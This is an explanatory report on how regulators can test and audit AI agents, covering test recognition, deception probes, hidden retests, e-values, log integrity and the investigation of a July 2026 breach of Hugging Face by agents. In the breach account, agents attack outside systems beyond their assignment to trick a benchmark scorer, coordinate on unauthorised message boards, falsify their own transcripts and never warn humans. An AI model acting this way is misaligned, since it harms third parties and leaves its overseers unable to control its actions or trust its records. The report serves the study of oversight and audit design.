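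Deployment data can make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and nearly 100 per cent of traditional tests.

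OpenAI checked the method by forecasting the rates of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour and comparing the forecasts with the rates observed after release. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI registered its forecasts in advance for one model, GPT-5.4, and made the others retrospectively.

OpenAI used this method to produce the simulated coding tasks on which it compared Astra and Sol. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, or about 1 in 1,600, and Sol 73 times, or about 1 in 740. If the monitor flagged the right cases, a developer's claim that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would have been true for Astra but false for Sol. These rates are much closer to what a regulator wants to know than a score on an artificial test.

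The method still has serious gaps. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages, which probably includes the worst catastrophes. Past conversations may not resemble what people ask a more capable model to do, and the simulation covers only the model's next response. OpenAI also changed the method so much between two releases that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

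Outside auditors don't have the private conversations, but they can do a rougher version of the analysis with public ones. When OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. That might be accurate enough for auditors to notice a large discrepancy in a developer's figures.

Internal measurements are the most direct way to address the problem of models recognising tests. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and others trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An auditor who could do this reliably would see how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. But Hua's team had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. With a model that hasn't been trained this way, an auditor can't easily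 tell whether the adjustment has worked or whether the model behaves differently during tests at all.

Probes may also reveal deception that a transcript doesn't show. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. At that accuracy, an auditor checking 3,000 runs, three of them deceptive, would get about 33 flags and could read every flagged transcript. But the accuracy may not carry over to a new model. Goyal and colleagues' probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and harmless odd habits caused errors in the probes in Taylor and colleagues' game.

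Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary trial that combines a probe with two other checks. The first changes parts of the model's internal activity to see which produce the safe behaviour, and the second compares the model before and after its safety training. An outside body would set minimum standards in advance, and the verifier would publish the result whether or not the checks succeeded.

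Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller versions of the second check are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set isn't yet practical in secure conditions for the largest models. A developer could also train a model to pass these checks, as it could with any other known test. Seth and Sankarapu say that if the trial can't produce reproducible evidence, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

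## How the order and timing of evidence change what it proves

A developer usually runs some tests, reads the results and then decides whether to test more, change the model, stop or publish. Two developers can therefore publish identical clean records that deserve very different amounts of trust. For example, one may have completed the 3,000 runs it planned, while the other completed its 3,000 after discarding four attempts that went badly.

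According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), testers of AI systems often use the result of one test to choose the next and stop after 10 to 50 cases. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but the usual statistical guarantees assume that the tester fixed the method and the number of tests in advance.

### Hidden attempts

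Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsafe systems. If a developer can retake it with fresh tasks and the attempts are independent, an unsafe system passes at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − 0.95^n. That is 23 per cent for 5 attempts, 51 per cent for 14 and 90 per cent for 45.

A regulator that sees only a passing result can be badly misled. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and the test passes 90 per cent of safe systems and 5 per cent of unsafe ones. A system that passes on a single attempt has about a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe (0.05 ÷ 0.95). If the pass was the best of 14 attempts, the chance is about 34 per cent (0.51 ÷ 1.51). Unravelling, in which developers disclose results because regulators would assume the worst about anything withheld, doesn't help here, because the regulator has a result and no reason to think that others are missing.

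If the regulator knows about all 14 attempts, it can make each one harder to pass. For the claim of 1 in 1,000, it would need to require about 5,630 clean runs in an attempt, instead of 2,995, to keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5 per cent.

Developers can have good reasons to repeat a test. They may have found a bug in it, or retrained the model after a bad result. The retrained model may be safer, or it may have scored better by chance. The regulator can't tell which from the best result alone, so it needs a fresh test of the version that produced it.

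### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of hidden attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many variants and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

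Picking the best score exaggerates a model's quality even when all the variants are equally good, because each score includes some luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena disputed much of this. It said that its rules on testing before release had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that picks the best of several scores exploits such noise.

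The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported simulated gains of roughly 50 to 100 points, but their figures for different numbers of variants are inconsistent. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and that its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Nobody outside Arena and Meta has the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so outsiders can't calculate Meta's gain. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

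Singh, Nan and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time per developer. Arena did neither, and its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets all developers test several variants privately and doesn't require those scores to be published. But if Arena tested a model before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

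This is a good way to correct the published score, because luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to the new ones. A regulator could similarly let developers choose their best checkpoint however they like, then test it again on new tasks. The regulator still wouldn't learn about the rejected variants, which might show how often the developer's training methods produce unsafe models.

### A score that stays valid when people look early

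A developer can also mislead a regulator with a single test by choosing when to end it based on the results so far. Suppose the agent's true rate of forbidden actions is 1 in 1,000, just too high for the developer's claim to hold. The agent would still pass a test of 2,995 runs, which allows no forbidden actions, 5 per cent of the time. After one forbidden action, the developer could extend the test to about 4,740 runs, because a test planned at that length allows one. It could extend to about 6,290 runs after a second and to about 7,750 after a third. With any one of these lengths fixed in advance, the agent would wrongly pass 5 per cent of the time, but extending the test up to three times raises that to about 11 per cent.

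With no limit on extensions, the unsafe agent would eventually pass. Zhou and colleagues note that a tester who continuously checks the results of a conventional test is certain to get a false positive eventually. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) describes the same mistake in software that releases an AI's answer as soon as one check succeeds, and compares it to p-hacking, in which researchers analyse data until something looks significant.

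E-values solve this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis, in a game that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Here the hypothesis is that the agent takes a forbidden action in at least 1 in 1,000 runs. The bettor starts with $1 and bets everything they have on each run. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence that it is false.

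Ville's inequality, which Ramdas and Wang's book *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents as the basis for such tests, limits how often the bettor can get rich by luck. Someone who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were 1 in 10, a bettor who stopped on reaching $20 would average at least $2 from a $1 stake, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit holds however long the game lasts, so the developer and the regulator can look at the score after every run and stop whenever they like.

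To make the bet, the regulator needs a rival hypothesis, such as a rate of 1 in 10,000. After each run, it multiplies the score by how likely the result was under the rival, divided by how likely it was at 1 in 1,000. A clean run multiplies the score by 0.9999 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0009. A forbidden action multiplies it by 0.0001 ÷ 0.001, or one tenth. The score after any number of runs is therefore

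(0.9999 ÷ 0.999)^(clean runs) × 0.1^(forbidden actions).

It reaches 20 after 3,327 clean runs, and each forbidden action adds about 2,557 more.

| Forbidden actions | Clean runs for a score of 20, with looks at any time | Total runs in a test of fixed length that allows this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,327 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 5,884 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 8,441 | About 6,290 |
| 3 | 10,998 | About 7,750 |

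A test that lets the developer check results early needs about 11 per cent more runs if nothing goes wrong, and rather more after a failure. But if the agent takes a forbidden action, the developer can continue the test and still count the earlier runs.

The result also depends on the choice of rival. An agent that takes a forbidden action in 1 of every 2,000 runs satisfies the claim, but its score would tend to fall because it fails much more often than the rival predicts. The regulator could instead use 1 in 2,000 as the rival. A perfect agent would then need 5,987 clean runs, but each forbidden action would only halve the score and add about 1,385 clean runs to the number needed.

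The same method can show that a claim is false, often much faster. Suppose the regulator bets that the rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000 or less. Each forbidden action now multiplies the score by ten, and each clean run lowers it by about 0.9 per cent. Two forbidden actions in the first 179 runs are enough to reach a score of 20.

Zhou and colleagues use a similar method for audits in which the auditor chooses each test after seeing the last result. They keep two scores, one for evidence that the system has a weakness and one for evidence that this auditor's strategy won't find one. In their experiments, the scores sometimes supported a conclusion after only 20 observations. But they warn that passing the audit shows the system is robust in general only if the auditor would eventually have found any weakness that existed.

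E-values don't protect a regulator from tests that a developer hides. Ville's inequality applies to one continuous score, so a developer that secretly starts 14 tests can have up to a 51 per cent chance of a false pass. If the developer discloses all 14 scores for the same agent, the regulator can average them, and the average has the same guarantee as a single score. One score of 20 and thirteen of 0.5 average about 1.9, which is very weak evidence. E-values would therefore be most useful to regulators if developers had to register each test before starting it.

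### Licences that unsafe developers don't want

A regulator can also give the score financial consequences. In Singh, Rodemann and colleagues' *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on the test results. The licence might, for example, set the highest price the developer can charge. In one design, the licence is worth the fee multiplied by an e-value, up to a cap.

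Suppose the fee is $1 million, the cap is $20 million and the regulator uses the score from the running example after 3,327 runs. A developer whose agent has a rate of 1 in 10,000 would get a licence worth about $14.8 million on average. At 1 in 1,000, it would be worth about $1 million on average, so the developer couldn't expect to recover more than its fee. At 1 in 100, it would be worth almost nothing. Developers that know their agents are unsafe would therefore stay out, even though the regulator can't tell in advance which ones they are.

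Singh, Rodemann and colleagues prove that such a scheme can keep out every non-compliant developer and attract every compliant one only if, roughly, any random mixture of non-compliant systems is itself non-compliant. Suppose a rule requires correct answers more than 80 per cent of the time for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95 per cent for the first group and 70 per cent for the second, and another scores the reverse. Both break the rule, but a service that picks one of them at random for each question scores 82.5 per cent for both groups, so the developer can get a good licence without improving either model.

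A limit on the average rate of forbidden actions doesn't have this weakness, because a mixture of agents with rates of 1 in 500 and 1 in 800 can't have a rate below 1 in 800. Checklists that require a developer to meet every item often have this weakness. The regulator can treat the mixtures as non-compliant too, but it would then reject some developers that meet the original rule.

The researchers tested one version, with a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, on two image classifiers that tell landbirds from waterbirds. The model that often relied on the picture's background earned less than the fee, while the model trained to avoid this reached the cap.

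The scheme assumes that developers know how their systems perform and want to maximise their expected profit. A developer that mistakenly believed its agent was safe would buy a licence. A poor score would then reduce what the developer could charge, but perhaps only after the agent had done some harm. The price limit also wouldn't matter much to a company that mainly wanted to use the model internally. The scheme also assumes that the test results are representative, which they wouldn't be if the agent recognised the tests.

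### Paying for another trial

Developers may also stop testing too early because they don't know whether their product is good enough to justify the cost. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how a regulator could encourage them to continue. Its example is antibiotics, but the regulator uses the same kind of score.

The developer runs a trial, the regulator sees the result and updates the score, and the developer decides whether to run another or give up. The regulator approves the product if the score reaches 20. It also promises in advance to refund a fixed share of the developer's testing costs, but only if it approves the product. More developers continue when the refund is larger, but the public also pays more for products whose developers would have continued anyway. The researchers give an efficient method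 for finding the best share to refund.

In one simulation, an antibiotic cures 65 per cent of patients, and the developer has to show that it beats a standard of 50 per cent. The developer can run up to four trials of up to 200 patients each. Each trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and approval is worth $240 million to the developer. Four full trials would cost about $248 million, so a developer that needed all of them would lose about $8 million even if it won approval. When approval is worth $2 billion to society, the best refund is 10.8 per cent of trial costs. After four full trials, the developer would get back about $27 million and gain about $18 million overall if it won approval.

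That refund raised the benefit to society by about 5.5 per cent over the same process without a refund. Allowing trials in sequence mattered much more. When both had the best refund, the sequential process did more than 35 per cent better than a single large trial. A regulator with little money could therefore get much of the benefit just by letting developers add evidence to an earlier test.

The model assumes that the regulator sees every trial, so it leaves out hidden attempts. The regulator must also know what approval is worth to the developer, which is hard to estimate for a frontier model. In AI regulation, a refund that depends on approval would be risky if the developer could influence the tasks or the scoring, because it would increase the reward for a favorable result. For tests of dangerous abilities, the regulator should probably pay for a completed test regardless of the result.

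### When an earlier result expires

A score applies to one system and one range of tasks, and both change during a model's life. During training, a clean result for one checkpoint may stop being true of the model within days. Early results are still useful as warnings. If the rate of forbidden actions rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,500 between two checkpoints, the regulator has a reason to ask for more tests before training ends.

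Staff may then use the model internally for weeks before customers do. Their logs are valuable because they record real work, which gives the agent fewer signs that it is being tested. But the company's programmers give the agent different tasks than customers will. Harm can also start at this stage or earlier, as it did in the Hugging Face breach, so a regulator that waits for the report published at release may receive it too late.

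Before release, the developer also has to decide whether it has looked long enough for problems it hasn't thought of. The Good–Turing estimate is a classic way to estimate the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. If six kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 3,000 runs, that chance is about 6 in 3,000, or 1 in 500. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing once the limit is low enough. On records of real coding agents, their method gave tighter limits than simpler methods based on Good–Turing.

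The basic method assumes that test tasks come from the same fixed mix as tasks in real use. Li, Hays and colleagues extend it to cases where the two differ in a known way, but nobody knows exactly what people will ask a new model to do. The limit is therefore least reliable just after release, when users start trying new things. It also covers only how often new kinds of failure will appear, and a single one could be a catastrophe.

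After release, the developer may change the weights, the tools or the filters. Some earlier results survive these changes better than others.

| Change | Results that remain useful | Results to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Proof that the last version had a dangerous ability | Failure rates and tests of safeguards |
| New tools or permissions | Tests of what the model knows | Tests of what the agent does |
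| New filters | Tests of the model without filters | Tests of the whole product |
| New kinds of user | Results for tasks that people still give it | The overall failure rate |
| A new method of attack | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |

In general, reassuring results should expire sooner than worrying ones. If a model could exploit a software flaw last month, a regulator should assume that the updated model still can until someone shows otherwise. Arena treats its own results as expired if a developer releases a model that differs from the version Arena tested, and removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate it again.

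Renewing all the evidence after every update would be expensive. A developer that updates its agent weekly would need about 173,000 clean runs a year to reach a score of 20 each time, costing about $520,000 at $3 a run or $5.2 million at $30. Checking 300 runs after each small update would be much cheaper. It would detect a rise in the rate to 1 in 100 about 95 per cent of the time, but a rise to 1 in 500 only about 45 per cent.

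Regulators could also use logs from real use to keep a running score, but a long safe record can hide a recent change. Suppose the score measures how strongly the logs favor a forbidden-action rate of 1 in 100 over 1 in 1,000. After 10,000 clean runs, it would take about 41 forbidden actions in a row to raise the score to 20. If an update then raised the actual rate to 1 in 100, the score would take roughly 6,600 runs to reach 20, compared with about 210 for a score started on the day of the update. Zhou and colleagues include versions of their method for detecting such changes. The usual approach is to combine many scores that start at different times, so that nobody has to guess when the problem began.

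### Acting before the evidence is complete

If evidence keeps arriving and going out of date, a regulator that waits for all of it will never act, but one that acts on the first alarming result may ban something useful or write a bad test into law. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, try to resolve this by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, limit what developers can do with their systems. Process rules, such as requirements to register models, commission outside assessments or report incidents, govern how developers work.

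Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted one. The count predates California's passage of SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

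Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, gradual social harms are harder to measure than test scores, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues fear that AI companies will do the same. That history is a good reason to check who is asking for delay, but it doesn't show that any particular request is wrong.

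Some people reasonably worry about premature rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wants lawmakers to wait until they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that policymakers should hold evidence of risk to a high standard if they pursue "highly committal" policies. But Bommasani's group also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reports, so its disagreement with Casper and colleagues about process rules seems smaller than the rhetoric suggests.

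Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the harm process rules can do, though. They describe the harm of a badly drawn registration threshold as a little unnecessary paperwork. This is fair for registration, but a duty to report incidents can discourage a company from looking for them, and a duty to run a particular test can commit regulators to a measure that later proves flawed. These problems are good reasons to design the rules carefully and review them often, but weak reasons to have none, because the regulator would then learn even less about what a better rule should require.

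Substantive decisions are harder, and the right standard of evidence depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a 30-day delay costs a developer $300 million in sales, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the model would cause $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. Ignoring other costs and benefits, the delay is worthwhile if the extra testing has at least a 30 per cent chance of finding and preventing the problem, so the regulator doesn't need to prove first that the model is dangerous. However, nobody can measure the 2 per cent with much confidence, and the answer depends heavily on it, as critics of early action rightly point out.

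A regulator can avoid an all-or-nothing decision by giving permission in stages. In the running example, a score of 5 takes 1,788 clean runs, and an agent that violates the limit has at most a 20 per cent chance of ever reaching that score. That might be enough for a closely monitored release to a few hundred customers, with logs that would add to the evidence, while a general release would require a score of 20. Staged permission works for agents that the developer can switch off if the score falls. A developer can't take back weights it has published for download, so the regulator should require the full score of 20 before allowing publication.

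## Evidence that can be produced again and evidence that cannot

If a developer keeps an old checkpoint, an auditor can test it again after the first results expire or are disputed. Nobody can rerun the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, so investigators have to work from the records it left. Much of the evidence regulators receive falls between these two cases.

| Evidence | What others can produce again | What they can only authenticate |
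|---|---|---|
| A benchmark run on a saved checkpoint | The whole test, if the tasks, tools, safeguards and scoring rules also survive | Which checkpoint the developer originally tested |
| A test of a live service on a given day | A test of today's service | The answers the service gave that day |
| A training run | A new run with the same data and code, at great cost and with a somewhat different model at the end | Records of the original run |
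| An incident | Parts of it, such as one agent's behaviour in a copy of its environment | Messages, transcripts and logs |
| An interview with an employee | A second interview, after the employee has forgotten things or spoken to a lawyer | Notes or a recording |

### Three ways to check a result

An auditor can check a claim that an agent takes a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs by rerunning the developer's test on the same checkpoint. If the developer's result was made up or due to luck, the new count should reveal that.

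The auditor could instead reread the logs of the developer's 3,000 runs. This may reveal forbidden actions that the developer's monitor missed, though it produces no new runs.

The auditor could instead test the claim by another method, such as writing new tasks or examining logs from real use. Only a different method is likely to show that the developer's tasks were too easy. But if the two methods give different results, the auditor still has to work out which one is wrong.

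Investigators can also repeat their analysis of an event even when the event itself can't be reproduced. To estimate how much of the agents' activity during the Hugging Face breach was covered by the transcripts they had, METR and Redwood traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later repeated this analysis on a larger scale. For their final set of transcripts, METR and Redwood also used a separate method to estimate how much activity was lost when the agents' software environments reset. Their estimate of 3 to 4 per cent was consistent with the message tracing.

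### Noise, bias and rehearsal

A developer takes a bigger risk by lying about a test that others can repeat. In the earlier example of a $1 billion fine, the regulator had to check one claim in five because each check caught a lie only half the time. If repeating the test were almost certain to expose a lie, checking one claim in ten would be enough.

Repeating a test also averages out luck. Suppose a safety test has a random error of 10 points and also overstates safety by 5 points every time, perhaps because the agent recognises the test and behaves better. If an auditor averages n repetitions of the whole test, the typical error (the root mean square) is

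√(5² + 10² ÷ n).

| Repetitions | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 points |
| 4 | 7.1 points |
| 25 | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points |
| No limit | 5 points |

The first few repetitions reduce the error a lot, but it never falls below 5 points. Further repetition may also make the auditor more confident in a wrong answer. After 100 repetitions, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would extend only about 2 points either side of the average, so it would almost always miss the true score.

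The auditor could do better by splitting the 100 repetitions between two methods. If each method had a bias of about 5 points and the biases were unrelated, the typical error of the combined average would be about 3.7 points. Two tests that the agent recognises equally easily wouldn't give this benefit, because they share a bias.

A developer can also prepare for a repeatable test by training on its tasks, if the tasks leak or an auditor publishes them. An auditor can reduce this risk by sharing the tasks with a second auditor in confidence and publishing them only after retiring them. A regulator could also use different tasks in each audit. A bank of 30,000 tasks, for example, would be enough for ten audits of 3,000 tasks each.

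### What stops a test from repeating

An agent has many parts that can change separately. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) lists several, including the model's weights, the prompts, the tools, the documents the agent retrieves and the computer it runs on. If a company updates any of these without notice, an auditor who gets a worse result in March than in January can't tell whether the first test was wrong or the service has changed.

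The model may also no longer be available. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach and barred its own researchers from using it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented experiments that could have explained the breach. The encryption suggests OpenAI still has the weights, so a regulator could ask for supervised tests in a secure environment.

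Even when every part of a system is preserved, the model's outputs usually vary from run to run, because it generates text partly at random. This can make it hard for an auditor to reproduce one particular action, though it matters little for measuring a rate. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a forbidden action on each run, an auditor who repeats the task 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. Failing to reproduce the action would therefore be very weak evidence that the original log was false.

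Events are harder to reproduce when agents influence one another. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face case, and a small difference in an early message could have changed what hundreds of them did later. Repeating the whole experiment might show how often such groups misbehave, but it would probably not reproduce the same sequence of events.

### What the Hugging Face investigators could examine

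OpenAI agreed to the outside investigation on 29 July 2026. The investigators were to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the hacking benchmark contributed to their behaviour.

The investigators did not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July.

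OpenAI's 37-page report also describes what happened before the attack and in the days after it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

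The investigators' understanding depended heavily on which records OpenAI gave them. They started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during their first visit. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion. After the second visit, OpenAI's larger version of the message-tracing analysis showed that these transcripts contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for the agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

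The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages from the main board. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of another six. From this and other evidence, they estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The estimate is reasonable but not very precise, since 93 out of 100 is consistent with a true share of about 86 to 97 per cent.

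The fuller records changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name, and that one of that agent's successors had coordinated much of the work. Their report would have included none of this if OpenAI had not invited them back after the two days it originally planned.

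### What they established

The report gives good evidence of the scale of the incident. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased research model. There is also some outside corroboration, since Hugging Face said it cut off the agents' access on 13 July and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time.

The investigators also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The evidence for this is weaker because it depends on interpreting the agents' reasoning, though the messages and the agents' other projects support the same conclusion. The investigators searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

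The investigators couldn't show what caused the behaviour. About 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's targets were impossible to attack in the way the instructions required, and METR and Redwood concluded that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible, but to test it they would have had to give the same model similar tasks that it could solve and see whether it still cheated.

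Such experiments matter because a harmful action can have an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that catching a model doing something harmful doesn't by itself show that the model knowingly acted against its developer's intent, and that researchers who looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The transcripts from the breach rule out some of these explanations, since many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. But the transcripts can't show how the agents would have behaved with different instructions.

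Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the narrow scope and the lack of access to the main model. The lack of access was probably the bigger problem, because more transcripts couldn't replace experiments on the model.

### Relying on AI to read the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of an English word). If all 1,300 averaged three million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 100 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators therefore had to delegate most of the reading to AI.

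They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the AI analysts' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

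Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had described a malicious software change in harmless-sounding terms. The first AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have exaggerated how concerning it was. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

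Asking Sol the same question again would reduce random mistakes, but not any bias in favour of other agents that all copies of Sol share. A LessWrong reader asked whether the investigators could have used Claude or an open model instead. Adding a model from another company as a second analyst would probably be a better check than using more copies of Sol, though both models might still misunderstand the same messages.

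The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so some of the others appear only as paraphrases. OpenAI also had the right to redact other non-public information. Ordinary readers therefore mostly have to trust the investigators' interpretation, which a regulator with the full records could check.

### Saving the system and its records

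The simplest way to make later checks possible is to save the checkpoint, along with the prompts, tools, safeguards and test environment. Storing checkpoints is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, a developer could keep 100 such checkpoints for $60,000 a year. Protecting them from theft and keeping the old software working would probably cost more.

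Saving checkpoints is already a normal part of training, so the technology is mature. But the regulator also needs to know that the developer kept the right one. At the time of the test, the developer can give the regulator a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the checkpoint file. If anyone later changes even one weight, the fingerprint will no longer match. Calculating a hash takes almost no computation, and the hash reveals nothing useful about the model. A match proves that two files are identical, but not that the developer used that file in the reported test.

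Companies should save the records of an incident before they repair the system. On 6 July, as part of fixing a security problem, OpenAI replaced a system that its agents had been using to communicate. This erased the agents' earlier messages, so the investigators couldn't read them. OpenAI also gave the investigators only one transcript from before that date, so they had to accept its assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

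Old records can also reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic missed a set of transcripts when it first searched for cases where its models had broken into outside systems. It found them in August 2026 while gathering records for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, dating from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. If it had deleted its records after six months, it might never have found the January case.

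The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asks companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Requiring companies to keep transcripts would support this, but transcripts can contain customers' personal information and trade secrets. A regulator could limit the burden by setting a fixed retention period for most records and ordering companies to keep those connected to an incident longer.

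### Logs that reveal tampering

Saved records are better evidence if nobody could have changed them unnoticed. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe four levels of protection:

- **Level 0:** Anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- **Level 1:** The log is append-only, so people can add entries but can't delete or reorder them.
- **Level 2:** Each entry is linked to the one before it by a hash, so changing one breaks the links that follow.
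- **Level 3:** The system also signs the entries, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the company's database.

A company that controls the whole log could still rewrite an entry and recalculate every later hash. If it sends the latest hash to an outsider every hour, it would also have to change the outsider's copy to rewrite yesterday's entries undetected.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood couldn't rule out that OpenAI's agents had altered their own messages. They thought this unlikely because the transcripts they read showed only failed attempts. OpenAI says the agents had administrator access to the system that held the messages by 19 July, and OpenAI made the investigators' copy on 20 July. A series of hashes held elsewhere would have shown whether the messages from 7 to 13 July were still intact.

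However, a protected log can preserve a false record. In about 7 per cent of the investigators' transcripts, agents had misrepresented actions while the system was recording them. These were all small experiments that the investigators found easy to spot, but signing the transcripts afterwards would only have proved that the false entries hadn't changed since. The recording system has to run somewhere the agent can't interfere with it.

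The log also has to contain the right facts. Nian and colleagues prove that leaving out a single required field can make it impossible to decide whether an agent followed a rule. In the running example, a log that records every network connection but not its destination can't show whether the agent reached a computer outside its workspace, however well the developer protects the log.

Keeping tamper-evident records needn't slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action before it happened and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, or about eight seconds over 1,000 consecutive actions. But only two of the approaches they surveyed offered such records.

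Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric shows what a fuller system might look like. It records an agent's run, signs the record, adds a trusted timestamp and enters it in an append-only log. An investigator can then replay the run using the model's stored answers instead of generating new ones. The replay reconstructs what happened but doesn't show whether the agent would do the same thing again.

NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. However, only 2 of 10 runs that used tools completed the replay, and the system captured only about 65 per cent of the evidence streams it should have. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes the software as experimental, and no independent party has yet tested the process for verifying its records. Someone who holds the signing key could sign a false record without detection, so a regulator might want an outside body to hold the key.

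### Registration and witnesses

A developer can make a planned test more credible by registering the checkpoint's hash, the tasks, the number of runs and the pass mark beforehand. To keep the tasks secret, it can register their hash instead and show the regulator the tasks afterwards. Registration proves that the plan came before the registered test and makes an unfavourable result harder to hide, but the developer may already have tried the test in private.

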